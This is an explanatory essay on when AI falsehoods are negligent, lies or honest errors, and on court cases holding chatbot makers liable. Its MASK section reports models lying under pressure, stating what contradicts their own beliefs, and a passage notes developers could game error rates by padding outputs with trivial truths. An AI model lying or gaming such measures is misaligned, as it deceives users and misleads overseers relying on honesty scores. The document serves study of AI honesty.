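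The other is to train a group of benchmark systems to estimate how accurate statements are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statement is negligent if both the human-led evaluation and the benchmark score it below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. The evaluators, who know about the misprint, might give "the last ferry leaves at 18:40" a score of 0.02. The benchmark systems, having seen only the operator's page, might give it 0.97, so it wouldn't be negligent. If they had also seen the harbour notice, they might give it 0.3, which would make it negligent.

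If evaluators compare assistants with each other, inventing birthdays looks normal when every assistant on the market does it. To address this, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own comparison system, though they admit that doing so for many fields would be expensive.

"Feasible" checks should include known techniques that a developer could reasonably have added, not just what rival products do. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*, four leading models gave wrong answers to between 28 and 47 per cent of a set of obscure questions. Asking each question twice, and abstaining when the answers disagreed, removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models. This check was feasible for all four, but none used it by default, so someone who compared them only with each other might wrongly conclude that errors at that rate were unavoidable.

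The standard could reward ignorance if a developer could escape blame by keeping its system uninformed. Evans and colleagues rule out the simplest version of this excuse. If a developer should reasonably have given the assistant the missing information, they would plausibly hold the developer responsible just as if the assistant had "knowingly" said something false. For example, a company that sells a ferry assistant without access to current timetables can't use that lack of access to excuse the assistant's false answers.

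Comparing an assistant with benchmark systems doesn't fully deal with ignorance that a whole industry shares. If no company studies how to detect words that an assistant has filled in on faded pages, no assistant's errors of that kind will count as negligent. Private knowledge raises a similar problem. A developer might have a good internal detector and leave it switched off to save money. If the benchmark systems have nothing like it, the errors it would have caught won't count as negligent. An assessor could fix this by also counting any warning signal that the developer itself had.

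A system can also meet the standard by saying nothing, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for usefulness as well. They would allow almost any claim with enough caution attached. An assistant could say the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues expect customers to dislike constant caveats and choose assistants that avoid them.

### One wrong answer and a hundred thousand

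So far we have judged answers one at a time. Suppose a popular assistant gives 10 million answers a day and 99 per cent are true. It then states 100,000 falsehoods a day, and its developer knows this in advance. Can the developer still say of each falsehood that nobody could have known it was false?

A false answer can be reasonable even when the overall error rate is known, if nothing distinguished it from the true answers beforehand. Someone who knows that about 100,000 of tomorrow's 10 million answers will be false still doesn't know which ones. If the error rate were reason enough to condemn each false answer, it would also be reason to condemn the other 9.9 million, which looked no better when the assistant gave them.

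An excuse for each false answer doesn't excuse the policy of answering. To defend the policy, the developer has to show that the true answers are worth the harm done by the false ones, and that it couldn't have prevented many more errors with reasonable effort. An excuse such as "the page listed the time as 18:40" is irrelevant to both points.

The more questions a speaker answers, the more effort it is reasonable to spend on preventing mistakes. A clerk who answers 100 questions a day with the same accuracy as the assistant makes one mistake a day, or about 30 a month. A new procedure that prevented a tenth of her mistakes would prevent three a month, which might not be worth the trouble. The same improvement to the assistant would prevent 300,000 a month.

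An average error rate can also hide where the errors are concentrated. Suppose 100,000 of the day's questions are about obscure birthdays and similar facts, and the assistant gets half of them wrong, making 50,000 errors. The other 9.9 million questions produce the remaining 50,000 errors, a rate of about 0.5 per cent. If the assistant declined the obscure questions, it would halve its falsehoods and lose about 0.5 per cent of its true answers. Once the developer knows this, it can't defend an invented birthday by pointing out that the assistant is right 99 per cent of the time.

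An excuse can also stop applying. If 300 travellers ask about the ferry, the assistant will repeat the misprint to all of them. After the first few complaints, the developer has been warned about the page, so the assistant's later answers may be negligent even though it is still reading the same page.

Evans and colleagues would judge whole systems partly by their average rate of negligent falsehoods. They warn that developers could manipulate this rate. An assistant that makes one false claim in every hundred could halve its rate by adding a hundred obvious truths to every hundred claims. Rare errors are also hard to measure, because finding a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations takes several thousand test conversations.

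Falsehoods also differ in seriousness. One formula in the paper scores each claim as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With *a* = 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. With *a* = 3, each half-truth scores only 0.125, so it takes eight to equal a complete falsehood.

### What critics think the standard misses

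The paper set off a long argument on online forums for AI safety research. One objection is that the formula measures how false a statement is, not how much harm it does. A claim that the United States has three billion people is much further from the truth than a claim that it has 370 million, but fewer people would believe it. If penalties don't depend on consequences, a company pays as much for a trivial slip as for an equally false statement that earns it millions. A fine large enough to deter the profitable falsehood might make most assistants unprofitable to offer.

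Critics also point out that a system can mislead people without stating any falsehood. One critic compares the standard to a rule that a strong chess program may not give checkmate with its queen. The program would still beat nearly everyone in other ways. In the case of the ignored warning, suppose the assistant had said only, "The operator's page gives 18:40." That statement is true, so it can't be a negligent falsehood, but the assistant would still have withheld the harbour notice and the traveller would still have missed the boat.

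Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer they call truthfulness amplification, in which a user who worries about being misled asks follow-up questions such as "Is that everything you know about this?" An assistant that had read the notice would be stating a falsehood if it answered "yes". This works for suspicious users, but someone hurrying to catch a ferry is unlikely to question a chatbot that has just quoted the operator's page.

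This objection shows only that avoiding negligent falsehoods isn't enough, not that the standard is wrong about them. The paper makes much the same point when it distinguishes the narrow aim of avoiding falsehoods from a broader truthfulness that includes not misleading people with true statements. It chooses the narrow aim because that is easier to check.

A more basic worry is who decides what is true. Critics point out that sixteenth-century evaluators would have certified an assistant that prescribed leeches for a fever. Powerful groups might also take control of the evaluators. Defenders reply that most questions aren't politically controversial, and that different bodies could offer competing standards. This reply is persuasive for facts anyone can check, such as ferry times, but less so for subjects where the evaluators and the AI systems have learned the same mistake. There, the standard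 would penalise any system that got the answer right, unless it expressed enough doubt.

### Where lying begins

Honest errors, negligent or not, differ from ordinary lies, in which the speaker wants someone to believe what she herself doesn't. To test models for lying, researchers have to work out what a model believes, which Evans and colleagues hoped to avoid.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from inaccuracy using 1,500 examples. Each example gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief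 itself is false.

By these definitions, the assistant with the wrong timetable was honest but inaccurate. The invented birthday wouldn't count as a lie either, because a model that gives a different date each time has "no belief" for its statement to contradict. So a low rate of lying on MASK doesn't show that a model rarely confabulates.

The main honesty score in *The MASK Benchmark* can even reward confabulation. The score is 100 per cent minus the percentage of lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief count in its favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 per cent of the examples, so it scored 73.4 per cent, yet no model in the main comparison was openly honest on more than 46 per cent of them. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader proposed leaving out the examples where the model neither lied nor told the truth, which lowers Claude's score to 63 per cent.

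Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A developer who improves an assistant's knowledge may therefore reduce its honest errors without making it less likely to lie.

Later results vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45 per cent for CWM, a coding model, and 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet avoided lying 95 per cent of the time when it could reason first. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the report counts only honest answers while the post counts everything except lies. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, although the company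 had just set a limit of 50 per cent.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that altering the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B raised its honesty on MASK from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. This fits the idea that the model's false statements under pressure weren't due to ignorance, since steering doesn't teach a model new facts.

It isn't always clear whether a model that contradicts its earlier answers is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt from the MASK benchmark in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a thriller-style scene in which the agent snaps to attention and gives his word that the documents are safe. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but the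 model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake caused by a bad source, much like the wrong timetable.

Ren and colleagues found some evidence that models recognise their lies. When they asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure, its account of whether it had lied agreed with their verdict 83.6 per cent of the time. The two disagreed in about one case in six. An assessor looking only for negligence can often avoid this difficulty, because it is easier to settle whether Gemini could have recognised that a statement was false than whether Gemini was sincere.

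### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic treat honest error differently in their published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking depends only on truth and confidence, so the wrong timetable falls into the bottom group with the invented birthday. This is sensible as a description of which results a user would prefer, but not as a guide to which answers the assistant had reason to avoid.

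The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives more weight to the speaker's perspective. Under it, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is close to the belief norm. Claude should also match its confidence to the evidence and admit when it doesn't know something. An assistant that followed these rules wouldn't state an invented birthday as fact, but it could repeat a misprint from an official page without being dishonest. Claude should also take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety, so if the traveller came back to complain, the assistant would still need to correct its error even though it hadn't lied.

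## How courts judge false statements by chatbots

Even if the assistant corrected its error, the traveller would still have a hotel bill for the night he spent waiting for the morning ferry. To get his money back he would have to sue, and he can't sue a chatbot. So courts look at the company behind the chatbot, and often at how careful that company was. They don't need to decide whether the model had an excuse.

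### Negligence and strict liability

In English-speaking countries, someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Suppose a ferry company misprints a departure time, and a traveller who relies on it arrives late and has to pay for a hotel. The company probably owes some care to people who plan journeys around its timetable, and it arguably took too little if it let one tired employee type in the times and had nobody check them. The misprint led to the hotel bill, which is the traveller's harm, although courts are more cautious about purely financial losses than about physical injuries.

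If the company had checked the timetable properly and still missed the misprint, a lawyer would say that it wasn't negligent, not that it was negligent but had an excuse, because its only duty was to take reasonable care. Negligence law therefore works like a non-factive norm.

Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay no matter how careful it was, as the owner of an escaped tiger would. Apart from special dangers like this, strict liability mostly applies to defective products.

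The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for errors that nobody could prevent at a sensible cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for carelessness in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers about ferries is wrong and leaves a traveller with a £100 hotel bill, an average loss of 10p per answer. An extra check costs 1p per answer and would catch half of these errors, saving 5p, so a developer that leaves it out is careless under Hand's formula. With the check in place, travellers still lose an average of 5p per answer, which the developer must compensate under strict liability but not under negligence.

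### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot's reply, quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another Air Canada page, where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

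Moffatt bought tickets there and back for $1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, took the airline to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. So the best-known argument in the case is his reading of the airline's position. He called that argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

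Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers false or misleading statements. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care but hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

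The finding about care is the least developed part of the decision. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested the chatbot. Rivers mostly discussed whether customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He used the language of negligence, but for a company that says nothing about its precautions, the result may be hard to distinguish from strict liability. An airline with good testing records might have done better.

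Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it both a milestone and an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem "rather superficially".

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023, according to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), journalist Fred Riehl used ChatGPT to try to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Beats The Charge* recounts that, after several attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real lawsuit did not accuse Walters of anything.

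Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on 19 May 2025, without a trial. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that she found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Riehl also had a copy of the real complaint and soon realised that the summary was made up.

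Cason also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the test was whether a reasonable publisher would have acted differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Walters also could not recover any damages, according to Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented OpenAI.

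The ruling rested on several grounds, so it doesn't show that a warning alone would have been enough. The finding on negligence is also narrow, because being more careful than one's competitors is good evidence of reasonable care, but an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 Judge Hand's court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most owners didn't supply them at the time. A future plaintiff could have an expert testify about a precaution that no developer uses by default, such as asking a model the same question twice.

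### After someone complains

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two AI developers, Meta and Google. He and Meta settled in August 2025. That October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI products, including claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and had abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist.

Starbuck alleges that he complained about Google's chatbot on X in 2023 and 2024, then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. Google doesn't claim that any of the statements is true.

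Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) on 24 July 2026. Under the standard she applied, Starbuck had to show only that he could possibly win, so the ruling was not a finding that Google had defamed him. Walters also got past this stage, in January 2024, but lost 16 months later.

Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, so he will have to prove actual malice, not just carelessness. In American law, actual malice means that the people responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Walters had argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make things up, but his argument failed because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the specific answer he sued over would probably be false. Starbuck's letters might supply such evidence if they identified the statements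 he is suing over and reached people who could have stopped them.

Starbuck also relies on the output of Google's own AI. The output said that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted, for now, that this might be true. Eugene Volokh, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), doubts that such statements by a chatbot are evidence of anything. He is surely right, because chatbots can invent confessions as well as criminal records, and they apologise for things they haven't done.

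A Minnesota case may test how courts treat a chatbot's false statement when readers do believe it. LTL LED, a solar company that trades as Wolf River Electric, alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the sources cited beside the claim made it look reliable. The case had not reached trial by July 2026.

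In American law, a provision called Section 230 broadly protects websites that host other people's words. Volokh and Bambauer, discussing the Starbuck case, explain why it offers no protection for words that an AI system generates. Even so, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

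### The Munich ruling

German judges have been harder on Google. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and described the company's supposed tricks, such as luring people into subscriptions. The system had confused the publisher with disreputable firms. One source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publisher.

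On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the overviews as Google's own statements because they contained newly worded conclusions and advice, as well as claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for them because only Google could influence the system that wrote them. The result is much the same as under the mouthpiece view of chatbots, but the judges reached it without relying on a theory of assertion.

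German courts normally expect a search engine to act only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation, because it can't check every page it links to. The Munich judges thought this protection didn't fit AI Overviews, since Google could at least compare each summary with its sources. They also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages hadn't made the false statements.

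That reasoning does not settle a case like the wrong timetable. If an AI Overview had accurately repeated a newspaper's false story about the publisher, Google would still have used its own words. But comparing the overview with the story would not have revealed the error, and the publisher could have sued the newspaper.

In Germany, an injunction against a false statement doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The court started from the principle that people must usually put up with true statements of fact that harm their reputation, but not with false ones. Few legal rules come closer to the truth norm. The rule is less severe than it sounds, because the court ordered Google to stop but did not award the publishers damages.

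The Munich ruling was not yet final when Rhein-Zeitung's *Landgericht* reported it in June. Days after that ruling, another German court ruled in LG Berlin II (2026) on AI search answers about imitation perfumes. That case concerned trade marks and unfair competition, so it bears less directly on false statements. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the two courts took different approaches to when an AI answer counts as the provider's own.

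| Case | False statement | Effect on readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Passengers can claim the reduced fare after travelling | Moffatt relied on it and overpaid | Airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement | The journalist soon saw that it was false | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
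| Starbuck v. Google | Starbuck had a criminal record, among other claims | Two people allegedly asked him about such claims | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| LTL LED v. Google | The attorney general was suing the company | Customers allegedly cancelled contracts | Before trial in July 2026 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | The publishers ran subscription scams | The court did not require proof that anyone was misled | Injunction, May 2026, open to appeal |

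### Whether a disclaimer is enough

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" helped OpenAI in Georgia but did not help Google in Munich. Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally free anyone from liability for making it. The overviews were complete statements with no sign that they might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The feature would also lose much of its value if people had to check every link themselves.

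Rivers reasoned similarly about Air Canada, whose chatbot had at least linked to the correct rule. In Delaware, Adams left the question for later because she didn't know how prominent Google's warnings were, how they were worded or whether they had appeared to the people who read about Starbuck.

A warning can affect a case in two ways. It may change what a reasonable reader takes the words to mean, as when a friend says "I'm only guessing, but the last ferry is at 18:40", or it may make relying on the words unreasonable. Neither effect makes the answer more accurate, so a disclaimer is weak evidence that the developer took care over accuracy. If a developer could easily prevent an error but posts a warning instead, it only shifts the work of catching the error to its users.

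Readers also learn very little from a general warning, because the same sentence appears under the wrong timetable and the invented birthday. A specific warning, such as "I found no record of this date," would be far more useful. Warnings don't protect people like Walters and Starbuck the way they protect users, because a user can decide to check an answer, but the person it is about usually doesn't know it exists.

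### Whether a known error rate helps the developer

Dr. Web's *Haftet Google bald für seine KI-Antworten?* cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times, in which AI Overviews were right in 91 per cent of cases. In response to the Munich ruling, Google said it invests heavily to ensure that the vast majority of answers are correct. Both statements can be true, and lawyers for or against a developer could cite the 91 per cent figure.

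A chatbot's error rate suggests that some errors will remain however careful the developer is, and the developer doesn't breach its duty by missing errors that no reasonable precaution would have caught. But a developer that knows the error rate can foresee the harm, so a court can ask why it didn't add checks or have the chatbot decline to answer more often.

Walters shows that knowing a chatbot makes errors is far from knowing that a particular answer is false. A complaint about the answer brings the company closer to that knowledge. The Munich judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a warning, but they didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. According to the publishers, a search eight days after their first complaint still produced a similar overview.

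### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, though it will cover few of the falsehoods discussed here.

One reason is that the directive mainly covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so the stranded traveller, a passenger in Moffatt's position and the Munich publishers would get nothing under it.

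The other reason is that the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

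A chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of medicine would be a harder case. Its maker could compare it to the newspaper, but the injured user could answer that a newspaper's paper and ink still work when the advice is wrong, whereas the software's purpose is to produce answers. If a court accepted this, the user would still have to prove that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong answer might not be enough. The maker could also normally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence is close to the feasibility condition in Evans and colleagues' negligent-falsehood standard, so even this "strict" liability depends partly on what could have been known.

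### Where the law and the philosophy part ways

American defamation law requires a plaintiff to show that a statement was false and, separately, that the defendant was at fault. These requirements resemble the distinction some philosophers draw between breaking a norm and being blameworthy for it, but they don't settle whether those philosophers are right. A plaintiff who can't show fault has no claim, so lawyers don't need to say whether the defendant committed an excused wrong or no wrong at all, which is the question philosophers dispute.

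Courts also consider harm, which is not part of the norms of assertion. ChatGPT's story about Walters was a confabulation, as baseless as the invented birthday, but OpenAI paid no damages because the only person who read it didn't believe it. The lucky timetable would never lead to a lawsuit, because the traveller caught his ferry.

By contrast, a company can be liable for a well-grounded falsehood on its own website. A tribunal that followed Moffatt would probably make the ferry company pay for its assistant's answer, even if the assistant had copied the misprint exactly. The traveller would have a much weaker claim against an unrelated developer that didn't know about the misprint.
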